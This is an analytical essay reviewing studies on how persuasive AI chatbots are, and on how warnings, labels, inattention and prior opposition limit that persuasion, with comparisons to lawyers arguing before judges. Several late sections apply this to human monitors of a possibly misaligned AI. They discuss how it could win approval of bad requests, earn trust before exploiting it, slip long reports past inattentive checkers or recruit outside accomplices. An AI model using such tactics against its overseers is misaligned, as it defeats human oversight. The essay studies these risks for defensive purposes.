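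The evidence suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones had any additional effect. The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the study, suggests that a model that packs in more and more information may run out of reliable facts and use weaker material.

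If that is right, how much a persuader gains by adding claims should depend on how well the listener can check them. A persuader can always add more, but only so many will be true and relevant. Listeners who can't tell which claims are weak will keep responding to them, as these listeners apparently did. If the listener checks, the persuader gains nothing from a false claim and may lose some trust.

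### Is information really what persuades people?

One set of results doesn't fit the information account. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The models argued about the minimum wage and about college fees for illegal immigrants. The same instruction to rely on information that the levers study used made no difference on average. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it made OpenAI's models much less persuasive. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by about 20 percentage points with a plain instruction and by only 11 when told to use information.

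Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers changed opinions no more than conversations with fewer. Opinions changed most in conversations where the persuading model suggested an action, such as signing a petition or calling a politician, and least where it rebutted the listener. But the listener's reaction may have influenced which strategy the model used. The model may suggest a petition because the listener has already been persuaded, and it has more to rebut when the listener keeps objecting.

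The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, and the researchers didn't count claims, so both accounts could be partly right. The results for GPT-5 are harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They suggest that raising claim density doesn't make every model more persuasive. A model that already argues well may do worse when instructed to use more statistics.

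The models also differed from one another. In the second of two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 by about 15, and Grok 4 by 12. In the first experiment, a human campaign video on immigration moved 13.5% of viewers, while the average for AI was 20.3%. That comparison favors the AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and the AI had a whole conversation. The differences between the AI models are a better measure of skill, since all of them had the same opportunity to persuade.

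### Where does the curve flatten?

The evidence for diminishing returns is clearest for model size. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, each further point requires about four times as much computing power as the one before. Developers may still pay for it because they have many other reasons to make models larger, but doing so only for persuasion would be expensive.

Technique is harder to judge because researchers can only test the methods they have thought of. Picking the best reply added 2.3 points to the freely available models and only 0.6 to the commercial ones, which were already better. The smaller gain may reflect diminishing returns to skill, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. A small gain from one method also doesn't rule out a larger gain from another.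 The GPT-4o update, which presumably wasn't meant to make the model better at politics, added 3.5 points to a model that was already among the best.

The number of claims made the largest difference, and its returns also seem to diminish. In the levers study, an AI that combined the most persuasive model, instruction and other features made 22.5 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 15.9 points. The average condition made 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points, so each additional claim added roughly 0.4 points. In the contest with the debaters, going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 per claim. Both per-claim figures are rough because other things changed along with the number of claims. They fit a pattern in which each doubling adds about 3 points, so going from 6 claims to 12 would add about as much as going from 37 to 74.

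On that pattern, a persuader could keep gaining by saying more, but the listener would have to read it all. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, or more than seven minutes of reading for an average reader. Doubling the length again would bring that to a quarter of an hour, not counting the time spent replying. Someone paid about £12 an hour to take part might put up with that, but few other people would. An AI could get around the limit by choosing its claims better or by coming back the next day, but neither of these contests tested how much that would help.

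These results don't establish a ceiling on persuasion. The highest estimate, 15.9 points, comes from models available in the first half of 2025, and it is an average over people who mostly had limited room to move on a 100-point scale. Among people who disagreed with the AI at the start, the same combination of features moved opinion by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 in the average condition. Better technique added about 11 points among these opponents and 6.5 among listeners as a whole. Opponents had further to move, which may explain the difference, but extra skill clearly still helped to persuade them. However, they had agreed to the conversation, and nobody had given them a reason to distrust the AI.

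## Do warnings, labels and prior opposition weaken an AI persuader?

Other researchers have given people a reason to distrust the AI by warning them about its motives, labelling its messages or letting it give bad advice. Warnings about its motives roughly halved the AI's influence in political conversations, while labels that only identified it as an AI had almost no effect. Most of these listeners were paid volunteers with little to lose, so even those who were warned were less wary than a gatekeeper with a strong reason to refuse.

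### Forewarned people argue back

Psychologists have studied forewarning since the early 1960s, using human speakers and written messages. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people who received the same message. Warned people were less persuaded in 16 of the 17 studies, and the average difference was 0.38 standard deviations. The warnings did not eliminate the message's effect, though. In seven studies that also surveyed people who received neither the warning nor the message, warned listeners ended up about 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than those people did, although the results varied a lot.

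Warnings seem to work by prompting silent objections. In three of the studies, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. This doesn't fit well with Mercier's prediction that tired or confused people become more stubborn. It also suggests that a gatekeeper with a queue of other requests may benefit little from a warning.

For a warning to work, people also have to care about the subject. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to listeners, for example by telling students that a new exam would start at once or only in several years. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't. Two very small experiments with enormous effects inflate the 0.92 figure, but a gatekeeper who must answer for a decision should still benefit more from a warning than someone filling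 in a survey.

A warning can move people towards the speaker's position before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations, and it occurred mainly when people expected to hear from an expert. Wood and Quinn think people give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, so it probably matters little unless someone makes a decision while waiting.

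### Warnings halved AI's effect on political opinions

Two trials in 2026 warned people who were about to talk to an AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident when they are wrong, can manipulate people if prompted to, and may present only one side. Participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale.

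The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but the pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not detectably lower people's trust in AI generally, so they seem to have made people more careful about this particular conversation.

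Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults. They chose 60 policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in the levers study, and presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. One group first saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and an order to hide its goal. Opinion in this group moved by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no card. People who saw the card also reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier and didn't leave the chat any sooner.

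Even so, 6.3 points is close to the 6.9 points by which professional canvassers moved unwarned listeners when they competed against AI. The comparison is rough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people were persuadable and had no control group that chatted about something else.

The card revealed several things at once, and the order to hide the goal may account for much of its effect. A dishonest campaign would not publish such an order, and there would be no order to quote if an AI had developed its own aims. Orchinik and Rand's result is more useful for these cases, because their general warning worked about as well as the one that revealed what the AI would argue.

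### A warning made little difference when the AI was debunking conspiracies

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it. They told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another 131 as a debate. Neither framing detectably weakened the AI's effect. With groups this large, the study would probably have detected a halving of the effect, like the one in the political trials, but it might have missed a reduction of a quarter.

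The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it to avoid facts and arguments. Halving the length of its replies, or telling it to inform people without trying to persuade them, made little difference.

Warnings may have less effect here because the AI had a better case. A reader who looks closely will probably find something missing from a one-sided political argument, but may find that a sound rebuttal is correct. If so, warnings would protect people from bad arguments without making them reject good ones. But the warnings also differed. Orchinik and Rand told people to expect biased or selective information, while Costello and colleagues told them about the AI's goal. An experiment that used the same warning for both true and false claims could separate these explanations.

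### Why AI labels change so little

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such disclosure by showing a third group a prominent label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinion in this group moved by 13.1 points, about the same as without the label. In each group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

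A label can also be informative without changing how persuasive a message is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

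The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written had no detectable effect on that increase. The results are hard to reconcile with the label reducing it by more than about 1.7 points compared with no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% thought an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. Older people moved about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was human, but they were one of several subgroups that the researchers examined.

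Knowing who wrote an argument gives a reader reason to resist it only if she thinks that author is more likely to mislead her. In the Bayesian example, a label would have to change her estimate of how often the speaker convinces her when wrong. Many people may not think an AI is more likely to mislead them than a human advocate is, and Gallegos and colleagues' label called the AI an expert, which may have reassured them. The successful warnings told people about the AI's motives and possible bias, which are much more relevant to whether it would mislead them.

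Warnings about targeting have also failed to make people less persuadable. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 432 to 669 participants each. Each participant saw 15 real political advertisements from Facebook, ten of them suited to their personality. Five of those ten came with a pop-up, which in the later studies told people that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. Participants rated the advertisements that suited them as more persuasive, and the pop-ups made no meaningful difference to those ratings.

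A pop-up like this gives people little reason to think the advertisement is wrong, and they may not mind an advertisement that suits them. But these studies are weaker evidence than the chatbot trials, because they measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were, which may differ from how much the advertisements changed their minds. In two of the studies, the instructions also explained microtargeting to all participants at the start, so they may have been wary even without a pop-up.

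### Do people bother to argue with an AI?

Knowing that the speaker is an AI may even lower some people's defences. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

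In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it. If forewarning works by getting people to object, this reluctance to argue could leave them more vulnerable to an AI than to a person with the same arguments.

These listeners were barely wary and had nothing to lose by changing their minds about exercise. People can also stop typing objections but still think of them. The effect may not hold for other subjects, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment in which AI conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

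### How well does prior opposition protect people?

AI's lead over expert human persuaders was larger among people who disagreed with it at the start, which suggests that opposition alone is weak protection. Elections are a harder test because voters have party loyalties. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

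As with campaign messages, Americans may have moved less because of party loyalty or because they heard less that was new to them. The gap between the two American results fits the second explanation better, because Harris had become the nominee only that summer, so an AI could tell voters more new things about her than about Trump. The larger effects in Canada and Poland also fit, since Mark Carney and Karol Nawrocki were both new to electoral politics. But the countries and candidates differed in many other ways, and the experiments did not vary how much voters already knew.

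In the original experiments by Costello and colleagues, published in 2024, talking to an AI reduced conspiracy believers' belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a correction. Many conspiracy believers distrust official sources, which might make them harder to persuade. But the participants had told the AI why they believed the theory, so it could answer their own reasons. Few human debunkers would know enough about every theory to do that, though Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do about as well if they had the same evidence to hand.

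Some believers didn't change their minds. Wardle, Brown and Scales analyzed the transcripts and found that resistance was central for the people most invested in a theory (*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, 2026). Several dismissed the AI as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." These people could reject what the AI said without thinking it was lying, because they thought it believed whatever officials had written. More evidence from the same officials would probably not have helped, so listeners like these may be close to a real limit on persuasion, at least by evidence. We can't tell from the quotations how common such listeners are.

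Opposition and warnings may protect people independently of each other. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who disliked the policy argued back more, but the researchers found no sign that revealing the AI's instructions worked better or worse for them than for supporters. General distrust of AI may also protect people. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it, but these people may also have differed from the others in other ways.

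### Do people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them?

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Americans take a ten-question quiz while talking to either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who tried to persuade them of the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not be helpful, so they were a little warier than most listeners. The most accurate quiz takers could win £10, as could the most persuasive humans.

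| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| AI | 82.4% | 55.1% |

*Figures from Schoenegger and colleagues. People without a partner answered the same kinds of question alone. For forecasts, arguing for the truth meant arguing that a recent trend would continue.*

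The AI turned roughly 22% of would-be correct answers into wrong ones, and the human persuaders turned about 11%. The people answering knew the advice might be bad, but this didn't protect them very well.

The AI's lead shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers went along with the AI about 13 percentage points more often than others went along with human persuaders. The humans' success stayed steady, but the gap narrowed by about one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers weren't told the correct answers until the end, but they may have noticed some of the bad advice on their own or tired of the AI's longer messages. The analysis combined good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether people became better at telling them apart or just less willing to follow either.

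Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested learning more directly. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how persuasive each AI was in the fifth.

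When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, which was not a reliable difference. People relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, and trusted it less only when they saw that it had been wrong.

Students who tested the questions for Jones and colleagues' experiments beforehand got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so the participants probably knew too little to check the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz takers could answer 70% correctly on their own, which may be why they seemed to become warier without feedback. A human monitor who can't judge the work independently would be more like Jones and colleagues' participants.

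Feedback can also help a deceptive AI. After four correct answers, the AI in the first experiment was still very persuasive when it argued for a false answer. An AI could give good advice until an important decision, then exploit the trust it had earned, and the listener would get the feedback too late.

### Does extra skill add less when listeners are wary?

To find out whether wariness reduces the returns to persuasive skill, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose a weak persuader moves unwarned listeners by 4 points and a strong one by 12. If a warning halves both effects, to 2 and 6, the extra skill still adds 4 points. If the warning also keeps listeners from moving more than 3 points, the effects are 2 and 3, and the extra skill adds only 1. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing a single persuader. They can't do it from the review by Hölbling and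 colleagues either, because it recorded the model, topic and format of each study but not how wary the listeners were.

Jones and colleagues came closest to the right design. In one experiment, some people had a full conversation with the AI, while others saw only a line stating its recommended answer. Conversations were much more persuasive. Both formats were more persuasive when the AI had a good record than when it had a bad one, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between them. This suggests that conversation kept most of its advantage even among people who had learned to distrust the AI.

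Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the AI's lead was smaller when advisers had been right only half the time than when they had a perfect record. This would happen if skill helped less with wary listeners. But people may also judge an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's, which would produce the same result without any difference in skill.

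The warning trials offer some indirect evidence. Orchinik and Rand had GPT-4.1 use either facts or emotional appeals, and found no sign that the percentage by which warnings reduced persuasion varied with style or topic. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, revealing the AI's instructions reduced persuasion on both the more and the less persuadable issues. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength or number of arguments changed how well a warning worked, though with only 17 studies they could easily have missed a difference.

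These results fit a warning that halves whatever effect the persuader would have had, at least roughly, though facts and emotional appeals are different techniques and not clearly different levels of skill. If the pattern holds, extra skill adds about half as much persuasion when listeners are warned. In the contest with expert persuaders, AI moved unwarned listeners 5.6 points further than elite debaters did before coaching. A warning would cut that lead to about 2.8 points, and a persuader twice as effective as that AI could move warned listeners as far as the AI moved unwarned ones.

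## Does AI persuasion work on people who did not agree to listen?

Even the people who received warnings had agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. Someone who gets a campaign text hasn't agreed to read it, and if she deletes it unread, the quality of the argument makes no difference.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. Persuasion needs both, so the two rates multiply. When Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest between AI and expert persuaders, the AI moved listeners by 13.9 points in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. If an equally persuasive AI approached 1,000 strangers and ten of them stayed to talk, the average shift across all 1,000 would be about 0.14 points. Doubling either the AI's persuasiveness or the number of people who stayed would raise the average to 0.28.

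A low response rate also limits how many people an argument can persuade. If only ten people in 1,000 hear it, it can persuade at most ten, however good it is. This limit applies whether the others ignored the message because they were suspicious or because they were busy. A persuader might raise the limit by writing a better opening line, but the conversation experiments didn't measure that skill.

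Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder for AI than persuading them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who measured AI's persuasiveness, share some of this doubt. Their *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear to what extent people would have long, fact-filled conversations with an AI outside a survey.

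### What does it cost to persuade a voter with a chatbot?

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 willing listeners. In one, a three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for giving unauthorised immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the other, a newer model did no better than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

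The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's social networks to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, at first offering no payment and later offering $1. They also worked out the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a site for paid survey-takers. For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading people with unskippable YouTube advertisements.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
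|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey-takers from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

*Estimates from Chen and colleagues. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports the policy, who may not vote any differently.*

Simon cites these estimates, as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, to show that persuasion is now very cheap in theory. But the chatbot's advantage depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and kept the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded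 voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly seven to ten times as much.

The researchers chose 1% because field experiments on campaigns usually find tiny effects. But the chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too. When the researchers compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta. If the chatbot's true effect were half the assumed size, its cost would double to between $96 and $148, and its advantage would disappear.

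The number of people who took up the offer is firmer evidence, because it required no assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73, fewer than one in 100, sent the chatbot at least two messages. If each conversation has a 5-point effect, showing the advertisement to 1,000 people produces 0.44 extra supporters. The YouTube advertisement has a hundredth of that effect on each viewer, but everyone shown it has to sit through it, so it produces 0.5 extra supporters per 1,000 people.

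Chatbots have become more persuasive since this study, which used models from 2024 and early 2025. A more persuasive model would presumably increase the effect of each conversation, but it wouldn't by itself make more people click on the advertisement.

### Why did eight weeks of covert argument do so little?

A persuader could avoid the struggle for attention by using a chatbot that people already talk to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

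Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Wariness can't easily explain the gap. The people in the covert group had no particular reason to suspect their chatbot, yet their views changed much less than those of people who could see that theirs was trying to persuade them.

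A more likely explanation is that the covert group heard much less argument. People may seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one, as we would expect if one user in ten had a conversation as persuasive as the open one and the rest had no persuasive conversation. Covert arguments also have to fit into the answer to some other question, which leaves less room for evidence. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs, even an AI told to be brief made about 18 claims per conversation, far more than would fit into advice about a mortgage. Timing may also have widened the gap, because the effect of an argument from the first week had longer to fade than the effect of a conversation at the end.

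If the explanation is that the subject rarely came up, a chatbot that steered people towards it might be much more persuasive. If the explanation is that passing remarks don't persuade, the chatbot would have to argue at length, and its users would probably notice.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for mass politics, although a real shift of 1 point among tens of millions of users could still decide a close election.

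AI can persuade people who have asked for an argument even when they don't know it is an AI. Researchers once posted undisclosed AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They never formally published the results, but their draft reported that the AI changed minds several times as often as human commenters did. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the tactics in those replies. The forum's users expected disagreement and had come to read it. In that respect they were more like survey volunteers than like the people in the covert group.

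### How did AI campaigning do in the 2026 midterms?

In the November 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns had chatbots text voters. A chatbot can hold thousands of such conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them, though he says he is personally against AI. The chatbots recorded what voters cared about, and only some of them tried to change anyone's mind. People in the business disagreed about their value. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes the head of one AI company who wants voters to be heard again, but also reports the view that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

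In one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to the CBS report cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). About two or three in every 1,000 targeted voters therefore had a long exchange. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 13.9 points seen in the contest with expert persuaders, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been only 0.24 points.

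We can't tell from this figure whether voters were avoiding AI or ignoring campaign texts in general, because there is no comparable figure for texts from human volunteers. The people who replied may already have supported the candidate.

Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated advertisements, at least $187 million according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. Tadepalli cites that figure and says Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. He also cites a report from Poynter, a journalism institute, in which campaigns acknowledged that these advertisements weren't very effective.

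### Have covert influence operations done any better?

Foreign governments and their contractors can use AI to write posts for fake accounts. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads on a scale of 1 to 6. A score of 2 can mean that the operation posted on several platforms without catching on among real users. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

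Real users who came across these posts had little reason to be wary, since the accounts hid who was behind them. The operations failed at the first of Zaller's steps. The Breakout Scale measures spread, so we can't tell from a low score whether the few real readers found the posts convincing. The report is also more than two years old, and AI has become much more persuasive since then.

### Does this record show that AI persuasion fails outside studies?

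Tadepalli doubts that AI is as persuasive in real politics as it is in experiments. In his view, experiments test persuasion in easy conditions, with people who volunteer their attention, trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. If AI were as powerful in real politics, he argues, the party that used it most should have gained a late swing that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, according to a *Washington Post* report that he cites.

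Poll errors can't isolate the effect of AI, though. Polls can be wrong because some voters don't answer them or pollsters misjudge who will turn out. If an advertisement persuaded people in September, the October polls would already have counted them. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, and voters weren't randomly assigned to see them.

The likely effects are also too small to detect in an election result, since an average shift of 0.24 points is far smaller than a polling error of four points. The record could therefore look the same whether chatbots are as persuasive as they were in the experiments or persuade nobody. Most of the money went on advertisements made with AI, which are a poor test of what AI can do in conversation.

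Successful persuasion may also go unnoticed. Tadepalli describes how a group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. But people often don't know what changed their minds, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. Although this isn't evidence that hidden campaigns are succeeding, it means the record can provide evidence against only large effects, such as an AI that reliably wins elections for whoever spends the most on it.

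The evidence supports Tadepalli's narrower point that AI can't make people listen, but we learn much less from it about what happens to people who do listen. A campaign could test this the way Kalla and Broockman tested canvassing, by randomly giving people who reply to its texts either a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one. That would require far fewer people than trying to detect a quarter-point effect across everyone it texted.

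### Does lack of attention protect a human monitor?

A human monitor can't delete the message unread, because their job is to read what the AI writes. Suppose an argument convinces one in ten of the people who read it. It would win over about two in every 1,000 voters if 1.7% of them read it, but it would get 100 of every 1,000 bad requests approved if monitors read them all. Each request also raises the subject of the AI system's argument, because it is a request for something the system is trying to get. The weak effect of covert argument in a general-purpose chatbot therefore offers monitors little reassurance.

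People who volunteer to talk to a chatbot may be unusually persuadable, as the transcripts from Prolific suggest. If so, the experiments overstate how far an average reader would change their mind. Monitors may also be a little harder to persuade than these volunteers, because employers don't choose them for their willingness to talk to a chatbot and can choose sceptical people.

Inattention can also be dangerous for a monitor in a way it isn't for a voter. A voter who ignores a campaign text keeps the opinion she had, but a monitor who skims a long report may approve it because nothing in it looked wrong. The AI system then gets approval without having persuaded anyone.

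Low response rates better protect people outside the organisation whom an AI might ask for help, but only if the AI needs many of them. At the response rate in the midterms, an AI that sent 100,000 messages would get 1,700 replies, and if it needed only one accomplice, it could concentrate on the people who replied.

Ignoring AI may also become harder. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which AI systems can target a person's allies and nearly everything that person reads, so that avoiding AI becomes impossible. No campaign in 2026 had close to that reach. A monitor whose colleagues also rely on AI summaries of the same project is already somewhat closer to that scenario, because the colleagues she would ask for a second opinion may have read the same account.

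## What happens when a person whose job is to check is argued with?

Prosecutors and judges are the best-studied example of people paid to hear arguments and then decide. They know that a defence lawyer wants the lightest outcome for the client, and they have heard many such lawyers before. Judges also hear from an opponent who will point out weaknesses. Both are therefore about as wary as professional listeners get. If wariness made persuasive skill useless, it would hardly matter which lawyer a defendant had.

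### How much is a better lawyer worth?

Lawyers' win rates are a poor guide to their skill, because good lawyers can choose strong cases. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) avoided this problem by studying the public defender's office in Las Vegas, which assigned most felony cases to its lawyers at random. They compared 76 lawyers across 11,866 cases. Overall, 39% of clients went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of one at the 10th.

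Some of that gap may be luck. The lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, few enough that chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points between equally able lawyers. But their results varied more than chance can explain, so some of them were better than others. Ten more years of experience went with sentences 1.2 months (17%) shorter, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

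Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, found a smaller gap between lawyers in the Texas county that includes Austin. The county assigned 180 private lawyers by rota to people accused of misdemeanours who couldn't afford their own. About 53% of the charges were dismissed, and a lawyer at the 90th percentile raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points compared with one at the 10th. The better lawyers were less experienced on average, whereas in Las Vegas they were more experienced, so experience is not a reliable sign of skill. Having one of the best lawyers helped Black defendants more than white defendants, mainly because of legally ambiguous cases. A lawyer's skill may therefore matter more when the law and evidence leave room for doubt.

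Weaker evidence comes from the United States Supreme Court, whose justices are among the most expert listeners anywhere. Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who argued before him, and Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs found in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2006) that lawyers with better grades tended to get more of the justices' votes. However, a lawyer may get a better grade simply because the case is stronger. The Monkey Cage's *More on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (2012) quotes the researchers' reply that the Court mostly agrees to decide difficult cases in which neither side is clearly right. That reduces the problem, but only assigning lawyers to cases at random could remove it.

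### What does a better lawyer bring besides arguments?

The largest effects come from Philadelphia and are probably due more to preparation than to eloquence. From 1993, the city assigned public defenders to every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer, and judges chose private lawyers for the others. Anderson and Heaton used this rota to compare outcomes for 3,157 defendants in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). Many defendants later changed lawyers, so the researchers compared people by their original assignment and then scaled up the difference to account for the changes.

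| Outcome | Defendants assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80% | −4 points |
| Guilty of murder | 57% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26% | −16 points |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28% | +21 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |

*Figures from Anderson and Heaton. The effect on being guilty of any charge is not distinguishable from zero.*

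The random assignment mattered. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same cases with the methods of earlier studies, which ignored how defendants and lawyers choose each other, public defenders seemed to make no difference to murder convictions.

The public defenders worked in teams of two, with help from investigators and from specialists who looked for evidence that might justify a lighter sentence. They also had their own budget for expert witnesses. The private lawyers received low flat fees and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. Judges and lawyers who spoke to Anderson and Heaton thought that the private lawyers prepared less. Much of the public defenders' advantage therefore came from extra time and money, not persuasive skill.

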